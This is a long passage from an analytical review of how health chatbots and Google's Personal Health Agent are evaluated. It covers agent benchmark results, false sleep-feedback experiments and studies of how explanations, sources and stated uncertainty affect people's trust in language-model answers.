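Google has published several health systems with larger evaluations. PH-LLM, which appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025, is a language model for sleep and fitness coaching. PHIA, by Merrill and colleagues, is an agent that writes code to analyse wearable data and searches the web for health information. According to Heydari and colleagues, the tests of PH-LLM did not examine numerical reasoning in depth, and the tests of PHIA did not cover expert knowledge or coaching. Their prototype, the Personal Health Agent, combines three agents, one each for data analysis, health knowledge and coaching.

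The first version of that study, from August 2025, covered 10 tasks and more than 7,000 human annotations. The version Heydari and colleagues published in Nature in October 2026 has 11 tasks and replaces some simulated users with real people. This table gives six of the results, starting with those that had the clearest standard for a correct answer. The baseline is plain Gemini, except for diagnosis, where it is an earlier Gemini-based diagnostic system.

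| Task | How the researchers marked it | Agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health exam questions | Answer key | 83.6% | 81.8% |
| Analysis code | Prewritten tests | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Diagnosis from symptoms (first suggestion) | Diagnosis the person reported receiving | 46.1% | 41.4% |
| Analysis plans | Language model using an expert checklist | 75.6% | 53.7% |
| Connecting different kinds of data in a summary | Five clinicians | 79.4% | 50.0% |
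| Trustworthiness of answers | 17 users | 96.9% | 38.7% |

The checklist for analysis plans included whether the plan checked that there was enough data for the analysis. Plain Gemini scored 5.3% on this and the agent scored 66.5%. This is a real improvement, because an agent that checks first is less likely to build an explanation on three unusual evenings, but many plans still lacked an adequate check. Data scientists also wrote tests for deliberately difficult questions, and the agent's code passed 79% of them after up to five attempts to fix errors.

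Diagnosis is the closest thing to a causal explanation that can be checked against a known answer. The researchers collected 2,000 accounts from people who had recently had symptoms, including the diagnosis each person eventually received, and a language model judged whether the agent's suggestions matched it. The agent's first suggestion was right a little less than half the time, which is respectable given only a brief description of common symptoms, and better than the earlier system. But a diagnosis is easier to check than the cause of a bad night's sleep, because a doctor has usually investigated it. We have no comparable figure for explanations of everyday readings. If a chatbot's first guesses about those were no more accurate than these diagnoses, it would be badly overconfident to present them as *the* cause.

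### Trust and grounding came apart

Seventeen people read answers to 50 health questions, each including personal details such as age or an existing illness. They judged 96.9% of the agent's answers trustworthy, compared with 38.7% of plain Gemini's. The two were about equal on relevance. Heydari and colleagues reported in the 2025 version that plain Gemini scored slightly higher on grounding its answers in the data, with 98.6% to the agent's 95.6%.

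The 58-point gap in trust must therefore have a cause other than the fit to the user's data, most likely that the agent searches medical literature and cites it. The users preferred its citations in 76.9% of direct comparisons.

A good citation is a sensible reason to trust a general claim, such as that alcohol can lower HRV, so the extra trust may have been deserved. But a user may also take the citation as evidence that alcohol lowered their own HRV last night, which the cited trial can't show.

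The coaching tests also suggest that users notice less than experts do. Thirty-one people held conversations with the coaching agent and with plain Gemini, and three coaching experts then read the transcripts. The experts saw an average advantage of about 10% for the coaching agent, while the users saw one of 3.5%. The experts preferred the coaching agent in 69.9% of comparisons on whether the conversation empowered the user, but the users were evenly split. Heydari and colleagues take this as a reason to collect both kinds of rating. It is also a reason for caution about using customer satisfaction to measure quality.

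### Conversations about someone else's data

Forty-five people each talked to three systems without knowing which was which: the complete agent, a version whose three specialists answered separately, and a rebuilt copy of PHIA. Of them, 46.7% ranked the complete agent first, 28.9% the separate specialists and 24.4% PHIA. Three coaching experts read the same conversations and ranked the complete agent first 66.7% of the time and PHIA 12.6%.

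The experts could judge, among other things, whether the data analysis looked correct, whether the health advice was valid and whether the coaching followed accepted methods. But each user was playing whichever of 50 personas came closest to their own health. Each persona combined readings and blood tests from a participant in another Google study with a background story that the researchers wrote with help from primary-care doctors. As in the glucose study, the data were real but the personal details were at least partly invented.

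Playing a role removes the one check an ordinary user has, which is their own memory. Someone who reads that a late dinner hurt their sleep can at least try to remember the dinner, but a participant playing a persona has only the persona's story. One participant praised a suggestion as "unique to me and simple to fit into my current lifestyle", although the data and the story belonged to the persona. The researchers acknowledge that matching people to similar personas can't remove this bias, and they want future studies to recruit people who respond as themselves.

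Using real people was still an improvement. In the 2025 version, a language model played the user in all 150 conversations, and human raters only read the results. Five experts gave the complete agent an average of 84.8% for overall quality in those simulated conversations, while three experts gave it 72.8% in the live ones. The other two systems also scored lower in the live conversations. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but the drop is a reason to discount high scores from tests with simulated users.

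The complete agent is also slow, taking an average of 205 seconds to reply, compared with 36 seconds for PHIA. The researchers told participants to ignore delays. A company that wants instant answers may leave out some of the steps that led to the high ratings. However, the tests used Gemini 2 models, which are now old, and newer models might do the same work better and faster.

### "Likely related"

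A quality rating can miss problems like the one in the prototype's sample conversation, quoted earlier. The reply gives low averages for the user's deep sleep and readiness score (48.9) and adds that the two are "likely related".

A rater could check both averages against the data. The reply cites the National Sleep Foundation for the general link between deep sleep and readiness, and a rater could look that up. The reply's follow-up questions are good coaching. It would probably score well for relevance, personalisation and tone on any of the forms described here.

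The averages don't show whether deep sleep and readiness are related in this user. Suppose the record covers 60 nights. Readiness might average 42 after the 30 nights with the least deep sleep and 56 after the other 30, which would support the claim that the two are related. Or it might average 49 after both sets of nights, which would contradict the claim. The overall average is 49 either way, so the chatbot could give the same reply in both cases, and a rater who saw only the reply and the averages would have to give it the same mark.

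The agent's data-analysis component could easily make this comparison. But a 14-point difference would show only an association, and if the company calculates readiness partly from sleep, some of that association is built into the score. The reply would be much better if it gave the two averages and left out "likely".

### The "safety gaps" in 17% of summaries

Diaz (2026) covered the Nature article for Becker's Hospital Review in *Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reporting that the agent "shows safety gaps in 17% of summaries". The figure comes from the test in which five clinicians read health summaries of 30 people, which the agent wrote from wearable data, blood tests and questionnaires. They judged 83% to have little or no potential for harm, 15% to have potential for mild harm and 2% to have potential for moderate to severe harm. If the percentages count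 individual ratings, 17% is about 25 of the 150 ratings, and 2% is three.

These are opinions about what could happen if someone relied on a summary, and no patient was harmed in the test. They also don't measure how many explanations were false. The main text reports how severe the possible harms were, but not what they were. A summary could be dangerous because it omitted an abnormal blood test, while one that wrongly blamed stress for a bad week could be safe. Most mistaken explanations of a sleep score would probably be rated harmless.

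The 17% figure is also hard to judge because the main text gives no matching figure for plain Gemini, and no doctors wrote summaries for comparison. In the glucose study, raters raised some safety concern in about 10% of ratings for both the chatbot and the clinicians, but that study used a different form and a narrower task. The 2025 version of Google's study described the safety ratings as "highly favorable". In Nature, Heydari and colleagues call the potential harms "non-trivial" and list safeguards for future versions of the system, such as detecting high-risk questions and handing them over to a clinician.

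The same clinicians rated 65% of the agent's summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of plain Gemini's. They also rated the agent higher for connecting different kinds of data, such as sleep records with blood tests. Clinicians are qualified to judge whether such a connection makes medical sense, but they could not tell from a summary whether it held for that participant. Ratings that reward connections also favor agents that suggest more of them.

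### What the rating forms reward

Google evaluates its commercial coach with a framework called SHARP, which stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. These criteria overlap heavily with the qualities in the glucose study. But a rater can judge the accuracy of a causal explanation only if somebody knows the cause. Otherwise the rater will check the numbers and the general medical claims and, if those are right, will tend to accept the explanation that connects them.

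Google's study of SensorFM, a research model for wearable data, used a more promising item, justifiability. A rater can judge whether an answer is justified without knowing the true cause. "These two things are likely related" would fail because two averages can't justify it, even if the two were in fact related in that user. Zhu and colleagues tried to measure something similar with their sixteen questions about overreach.

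The ratings depend heavily on the instructions, though. A doctor may consider an explanation justified because it agrees with what is known about patients in general, which is the right standard for many health questions. For a question about one person's Thursday night, the rating form would have to require justification from that person's record. The Decoder reports that the SensorFM researchers tested their health agent only on single responses, so the ratings don't show how it handles follow-up questions such as "What else could it be?" Many of the health markers in the study also came from questionnaires, medication records or people's own reports, without clinical confirmation.

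Researchers could test whether experts rate true explanations higher than false ones by deliberately including some false ones. The 100 synthetic people that Li and colleagues created would suit this test because the software stores the cause of each change in their readings. Half the raters could read an explanation that names the stored cause, and the other half an equally fluent one that names a different cause. If both versions received the same ratings, high ratings would not be evidence that an explanation was true. Neither the glucose study nor the tests of the Personal Health Agent included such a check.

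### Trials in daily life

Researchers could also judge a coach by whether it helps people, whatever experts think of its answers. Heydari and colleagues measured the quality of conversations and short tasks. They state that they did not test whether the coach helped people, and they call for longer studies of behaviour and health.

A four-week trial with 54 people compared the full version of Bloom, the coaching app described earlier, with a version without the language model. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, but those with the language model reported enjoying exercise more and believing more strongly in its benefits.

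The trial was small and could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them had to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that would be a large effect for a chatbot. The increase in both groups is also weak evidence for the rest of the app, because people tend to join such studies when they are ready to change, and there was no group without an app. The result is still a useful warning, because someone who looked only at the users of the full app would have seen their activity rise and might have credited the chatbot.

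A seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot with 81 people was also disappointing. The chatbot's language-model features had done well in the developers' own tests but did not consistently benefit users. Such tests are useful because a chatbot that fails them is unlikely to help anyone, but they are a poor substitute for a trial.

Neither trial measured whether the chatbot's explanations were true, and better results would not have shown that they were. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that late dinners are lowering his heart rate variability (HRV). He starts eating earlier, which also leads him to drink less alcohol, and his HRV rises. A trial would count this as a success even if the timing of his dinners had no effect. It could also count a correct explanation as a failure if the user found it too inconvenient to act on.

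A trial could test the explanations themselves by randomizing the coach's suggestions. Each time the coach identified a habit as a cause, the app would randomly suggest changing either that habit or another plausible one, with the same confidence in either case. If the coach's explanations contained real information about its users, users should improve more when told to change the habit it had identified. The difference would probably be small, so the trial would need many users. Companies with millions of subscribers could run one within weeks.

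## Experiments with false feedback about people's own bodies

Psychologists can study belief in health feedback without knowing the true cause of a reading, because they invent the reading or its interpretation and so know it has no basis. They then measure whether people believe it and how it affects them. Most of these experiments predate health chatbots and used scores, meters or short messages. They are still relevant because they study how people respond to feedback, and people have changed much less than the software.

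### False sleep scores

In the best-known experiment, Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, gave students a made-up figure for how much of the previous night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The students first had a five-minute lesson, which included the claim that people with less than 20% REM sleep tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory. An experimenter then attached sensors, said they could detect last night's REM sleep from today's pulse and brain waves, and pretended to calculate a result, which was either 16.2% or 28.7%, assigned at random. The students then heard a digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it.

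Fifty students took part in the first experiment. In the second, 56 students received false results. A different experimenter, who did not know what each student had been told, then gave them the adding test and three other tests.

| Test | Average score after "bad" sleep | After "good" sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, first experiment | 22.1 | 34.8 |
| Adding digits, second experiment | 26.2 | 32.2 |
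| Naming words that start with a given letter | 43.9 | 51.0 |
| Matching symbols to numbers | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| Repeating a list of digits | 7.1 | 7.3 |

The differences on the last two tests could easily be due to chance. The gap on the adding test was about 2.1 standard deviations in the first experiment but 0.8 in the second, so the first experimenter's expectations may have contributed to the original result. An effect of 0.8 would still be large for one false number.

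The Conversation's *Think positively about sleep by all means* objects that nobody recorded how the students had actually slept. Random assignment mostly answers this, because it tends to spread good and bad sleepers evenly between the groups. A more serious problem is that the students had just learned that bad sleepers do worse on such tests, so some may have tried less hard or played along. Draganich and Erdal added control groups to check for this, but the check is weak because those students received neither the lesson nor a false result.

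In *Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance*, Rahman, Rood and colleagues (2020) gave 16 healthy people eight hours in bed one night and five the next, with clocks that ran fast, slow or normally. People reacted faster after the five-hour night if they thought they had had eight hours, and slower after the eight-hour night if they thought they had had five. This supports the idea that beliefs about sleep can affect performance, but the sample was very small and Rahman and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

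A larger trial, closer to how people use wearables, found no such effect on performance. Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that appeared to measure their sleep and showed them a false good or bad result when they got up. By evening, those shown the bad result felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 more sleepy or fatigued than those shown the good one. But on a test of reaction speed and attention the groups differed by only 0.12, which was not significant. With about 31 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect on performance. It also had no group without feedback, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the bad result harming people and how much from the good one helping.

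### Readiness, stress and mood

False feedback also affected how runners felt more than how they performed. Carnes (2026), in *Are Predictive Metrics by Wearables "Unproductive"?*, had 19 recreational runners complete three 5-km time trials, each after a sham analysis by an invented wearable. One analysis gave no feedback, one reported good recovery and one reported poor recovery. The runners felt readier after the good report and ran the fourth kilometre about five seconds faster than after the bad one, but their overall times were similar. They also rated their performance higher after the good report, at 86 millimetres along a rating line compared with 74. A runner who judged the device by how well the run seemed to go would probably have concluded that it was right, even though overall times barely differed.

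Those experiments mostly tested false scores, but a chatbot usually adds an interpretation. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) tested interpretations directly. In the study, 64 people saw data on their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and can't by itself distinguish excitement from distress. The system displayed the data with a description of the person as "alert and engaged", with a description of them as "stressed", or with no interpretation. The interpretations significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Some participants overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings. People deferred to the system even though they described ways of testing it.

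People may keep a false belief about a system even after using it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who were told that a sham system adapted to their bodily signs of stress still believed this after using it, although the description did not change how hard they found the task. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) reports that the placebo effect persisted in a letter-recognition task even when researchers described the AI as stressful and harmful to performance. A warning under a chatbot's answer may therefore reduce trust less than its developer hopes, although recognizing letters is very different from interpreting health advice.

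### Why a random answer seems to fit

People also tend to recognize themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a supposedly individual profile. The profiles were all the same, and Forer had taken the text largely from an astrology book. One statement described the reader as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated the profile's accuracy at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

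Their ratings had some basis, because most of the statements probably were true of them. Their mistake was to treat a good fit as evidence that the test had revealed something specific to them. "Stress may be affecting your recovery" works in much the same way. Almost everyone can recall some recent stress, so the sentence will seem to fit whether the chatbot has analysed a year of readings or none.

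In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017), twelve people wrote about three emotional events from the past three days while an "E-meter" appeared to judge how positive their writing was. The meter actually moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slow drift up or down. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and almost twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate.

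Twelve people are too few to estimate how common such trust is, and Springer and colleagues adjusted the design after each of the first four. A meter that drifts at random will also match the overall mood of someone's writing about half the time, so some participants saw output that fit by chance. Participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and concluded that it recognised pleasant words. Another excused its errors by saying "I did not give it enough to work with". A third thought their writing was close to neutral but attributed the meter's very negative result to a hard week.

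A person who can explain away a mismatch like this has almost no reason to doubt the system, because they can take a reading that matches their writing as correct and attribute any other reading to a deeper feeling. Springer and colleagues describe similar deference in earlier research on KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Users could correct the program's description of them but hesitated to do so, even when they disagreed with it.

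### When poor sleep explains a bad day

A health explanation can also change the experiences that a person would use to check it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005). Semler and Harvey gave 22 university staff and students with insomnia a movement-sensing watch and a bedside box. On three mornings the box displayed a sleep quality of 1 (poor) or 4 (good), in an order fixed in advance. The watch estimated that participants slept an average of 7.2 hours before poor scores and 7.3 hours before good ones.

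On days with a bad score, people reported more worrying thoughts and felt sleepier, at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 on days with a good score. They also paid more attention to signs such as heavy eyes, aching muscles and poor concentration, and did more to protect themselves, such as napping, cancelling plans or exercising less because they felt tired. All four differences were statistically significant across the three days, although on the third day people watched for symptoms slightly more after good scores than after bad ones.

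Suppose a man sleeps as well as usual, but a difficult client puts him in a bad mood. He loses his temper in a meeting and forgets a phone call. His health coach then tells him that poor sleep caused his bad day.

He recalls waking at three in the morning. He wakes at three on most nights, but after a good day he has no reason to think about it. In the afternoon he watches for tiredness. Suppose he has four sleepy moments on an ordinary afternoon and usually notices one. If he now notices three, he will seem three times as tired as usual, even though he is no more tired.

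Then he skips the gym and takes a nap at six. Without exercise he feels sluggish that evening, which he also blames on the previous night. If the nap keeps him awake until one, his ring will record a bad night, and in the morning the coach will be explaining a night that really was short. He will really be tired by then, even though the first explanation was wrong.

The coach's message can make his tiredness weaker evidence that poor sleep caused a bad day, because he is now watching for it. Suppose that, without the message, he would notice tiredness on 90% of bad days caused by poor sleep and 50% of bad days with other causes. If he considered the two equally likely at first, noticing tiredness should raise the probability of poor sleep to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50), or about 64%. After the message, he might notice tiredness on 95% of the first kind of day and 90% of the second, so noticing it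 should raise the probability to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If he still believes 64%, the extra 13 percentage points are over-trust.

He could avoid much of this by writing down how tired he feels before opening the app. Two of the sleep experiments made it harder for people to compare their own impressions with the scores they were given. Semler and Harvey wanted the scores to be believable, so they did not ask people to record how well they thought they had slept. Draganich and Erdal's experimenter told students that people's own ratings have little to do with how well they actually slept.

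### When false feedback fails

Some people reject feedback that doesn't match their experience. Semler and Harvey excluded six people who had not believed the scores on one or more mornings, about one in five of those who otherwise qualified. The results therefore cover only people who believed the scores every morning, and the average effect on everyone would probably be smaller. The researchers also never used the top score of 5, "excellent", because people in a pilot test had not found it believable.

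Draganich and Erdal also found a hint that students did not entirely give up their own judgment of their sleep. Among students given the "bad" result, those who felt they had slept deeply named more words than those who felt they had slept lightly, with a correlation of 0.52. But the pattern appeared on only one of the four tests, so it may be due to chance.

*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* (Robson, Ellis and Elder, 2022) reports a clearer null result. After keeping sleep diaries for a week, participants were emailed a false sleep score out of 100, either 92 with a smiling face or 22 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the low score did not lead to more racing thoughts at bedtime or worse reported sleep over the following week. Reported sleep rose by 8 minutes a night in the low-score group and 13 in the high-score group, a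 difference that could easily be due to chance.

Robson and colleagues measured later sleep and bedtime worry, while Gavriloff and colleagues measured daytime alertness and fatigue, so this result is not a failed replication of the insomnia trial. It suggests that a single bad score does little harm to sleep over the next week. Robson and colleagues recruited people who described themselves as good sleepers and suggest that such people may be better protected from false feedback. However, their participants averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire about sleep problems, almost the same as the 9.6 among Semler and Harvey's participants with insomnia. Either many of the self-described good sleepers slept badly or something went wrong with the scoring, so the study is poor evidence that healthy sleep protects people.

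Showing people how a system works can also weaken their trust. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested a working emotion detector. Greater transparency led some users to think the detector was more accurate and others to think it was less accurate. Explanations let people notice errors, but those who notice errors in a working system may trust it too little.

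### From scores to conversations

Feedback about the body can change how people say they feel, and this is the finding most likely to apply to chatbots. Studies found this effect in people with insomnia, in runners and in people judging their own emotions. The evidence that feedback changes performance is much weaker, since two small studies found an effect and two others found little or none. A user told that they slept badly may well feel worse, but we shouldn't assume that they will work or drive less well.

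None of these experiments used a language model, and few tested a causal explanation of a reading. An explanation that names a specific cause, such as an argument with a sister, might have a stronger effect than a score, because the user would know which memories to search. The user might also find it easier to reject if the argument was trivial or happened after the reading.

Repetition could matter too. Semler and Harvey's participants saw three scores and Robson's saw one, but a subscriber may read an explanation every morning for a year. Subscribers might learn to ignore the explanations, or they might become convinced that they sleep badly. These experiments were too short to show which is more likely.

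Lee and Calvo worry most about unrequested messages. An alert about high stress could make an anxious user more anxious and raise their heart rate, and the next reading would then seem to confirm the alert. They argue this without testing it in an experiment, but it follows the same pattern as the man's afternoon. They propose asking the user about other causes first and describing the signal neutrally, as "heightened arousal".

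Users can also reply to a chatbot, which they can't do with a grey box. If someone replies "I slept fine", the chatbot might apologize and ask a better question about the day. Or it might fluently explain that people often misjudge their own sleep, which is true of many people and is close to what Draganich and Erdal's experimenter said to make a false result believable.

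## Experiments on trust in language-model explanations

The false feedback in those experiments was mostly a score or a short label, while a chatbot gives a paragraph of reasons. Researchers have tested how such paragraphs affect belief by giving people language-model answers, some right and some wrong, and recording which ones they accept. Most of the questions came from exams, trivia or medicine, where the correct answers are known.

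### Why a fluent explanation persuades

People tend to believe text that is easy to read. In 1999, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often. Language models write smoothly whether the content is right or wrong, so readers can't use smoothness to judge whether an answer is true.

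Evidence is also more convincing when it forms a story of causes and effects. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie tested this in 1988 with mock jurors in a murder case. All the jurors received the same evidence, but the researchers arranged one side's evidence in chronological order and the other side's witness by witness. The share of jurors who voted guilty was 78% when the prosecution's evidence was chronological and 31% when the defence's was.

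People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices.

A chatbot might write, "Your short night raised your stress hormones, which made your cells respond less to insulin, so the same lunch pushed your glucose higher." The explanation is easy to read and puts the events in causal order. A user may then feel they understand their glucose, though few could explain what insulin does to a cell. Each step may be sound as general physiology, but the user has no evidence that it happened in their body that day.

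None of the three experiments involved a chatbot, so they can't show how much each effect matters for health advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews later research and adds that superficial features of an explanation have more influence when people have little time or knowledge. People often lack both when they check a health app.

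### Explanations of exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted to test people who could follow an explanation but couldn't check the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates. They gave each participant eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

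The researchers randomly divided 125 people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw the *reasoning trace*, which is the text the model generated while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an explanation, written afterwards, of why the answer was right. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer.

Palod and colleagues measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

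false trust = wrong answers judged right / all answers judged right

The table gives their results.

| Shown with the answer | Answers judged right | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
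| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's main claim is that reasoning traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. But by the paper's own formula, the answer-only group had the most false trust, at 47.3%. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell whether an answer was correct when they saw nothing else. That may be true, but the figure still contradicts the main claim.

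False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they also accept enough extra right ones. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is therefore a better measure of harm. Because half of all the answers were wrong, this share equals the proportion of answers accepted, multiplied by false trust and divided by 0.5. It was about 54% for the answer-only group (0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5), 58% with a supporting explanation, and 47% with arguments on both sides.

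These figures fit the paper's account better, but the differences are small for a sample this size. Based on the percentages, the answer-only group accepted 52 of 96 wrong answers, the group with supporting explanations 58 of 100, and the group with two-sided arguments 45 of 96. (Two of the groups seem to have had 24 people in the analysis.) The difference between any two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Compared with the answer-only group, acceptance was only 4 points higher with supporting explanations and 7 points lower with two-sided arguments. Even the 11-point gap between those last two groups would arise by chance about one time in nine. This calculation treats every judgment as independent, although each person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

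The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. A trial would need about 180 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

Palod and colleagues' figures also don't support their claim that two-sided arguments were the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones whether they saw two-sided arguments or the reasoning trace, compared with 6 points when they saw only the answer. Participants who said they couldn't solve the problem most resemble a user with no way to check a health explanation. They did slightly better with the trace, judging 58.9% of answers correctly, than with two-sided arguments, where they judged 56.7% correctly.

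Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the supporting explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the supporting explanations contained no information about the AI's reasoning, because a different model had written them from only the problem and the finished answer.

People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The traces people found unhelpful may have been visibly muddled, which would be a useful warning sign. Health companies usually show users tidier text, which may lack that warning.

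### The better evidence that explanations mislead

Kim and colleagues tested explanations on a larger sample of 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented AI called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

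| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta from 70% to 79% when it was right and from 73% to 80% when it was wrong, averaged over the answers with and without sources. This experiment gives much better evidence than the exam study did that explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

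Participants also rated how well Theta justified its answers on a seven-point scale. Explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. If the same happens with health chatbots, a persuasive explanation of a bad night's sleep would discourage users from asking about other possible causes.

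The study's overall rates exaggerate how often people believe false answers, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot test had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions sounded especially plausible, so people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, even without an explanation. The choice of questions doesn't affect the comparison between answers with and without explanations.

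People were more suspicious of explanations that contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally in the model's text and weren't randomly assigned, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

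This is only mildly reassuring for health explanations. If a chatbot attributes high glucose to a short night's sleep while the chart beside it shows eight hours, the user can notice the contradiction. But a false explanation can also be consistent with every reading on the chart.

### Whether sources help

Sources worked better than explanations in the same experiment. On average across answers with and without explanations, source links raised agreement with right answers from 73% to 77% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 81% to 73%. People spent longer on questions with links, especially when Theta was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source.

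However, 189 of the 308 participants clicked on no links. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they hadn't. The people who clicked may also have been more careful, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. In a smaller study where participants thought aloud in front of a researcher, the clicking rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Surveys may therefore overstate how much people check at home.

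Kim and colleagues used real sources that were relevant and mostly accurate. They warn that poor sources could increase over-trust by making an answer look trustworthy. Even a good source has limits in health coaching, because a trial on sleep and insulin can't show what raised one user's glucose on a given day.

Language models can mislead doctors too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians who assess skin conditions in their work. It gave them a model's answers with citations, without telling them beforehand that some of the answers and citations were wrong. Across 736 pairs of decisions, the physicians became more accurate with the model's help but also relied on some of its false answers. A study that reported only average accuracy would miss this over-reliance.

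### Longer answers and stated doubt

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to each estimate the probability that a language model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions were correct. In the main comparison, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model claimed to be. For one model, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

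Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

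The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did after reading ordinary explanations (AUC about 0.75 to 0.78, against about 0.59 to 0.60 on the same questions), so the explanations left out useful information. By design, the experiments included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right only 50–63% of the time. People used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally overestimate that accuracy, which could explain some of their overconfidence, but not why they were so poor at telling which answers were right.

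Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began with "I am sure". They then estimated that if the wording matched the models' internal confidence, people's confidence would be closer to the models' accuracy, and people would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

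This was a simulation, though. The researchers took judgments they had already collected and kept only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They didn't test a chatbot that worked this way on new participants. People who saw doubt expressed in every third answer might start to ignore it, or might stop using the chatbot.

Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

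| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in the full list is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, though the difference between 4% and 96% is too large to be. These phrases express doubt about a whole answer, but health coaches usually put the doubt inside an explanation, as in "poor sleep may have contributed". That wording contains no instruction to look elsewhere, and neither experiment tested it.

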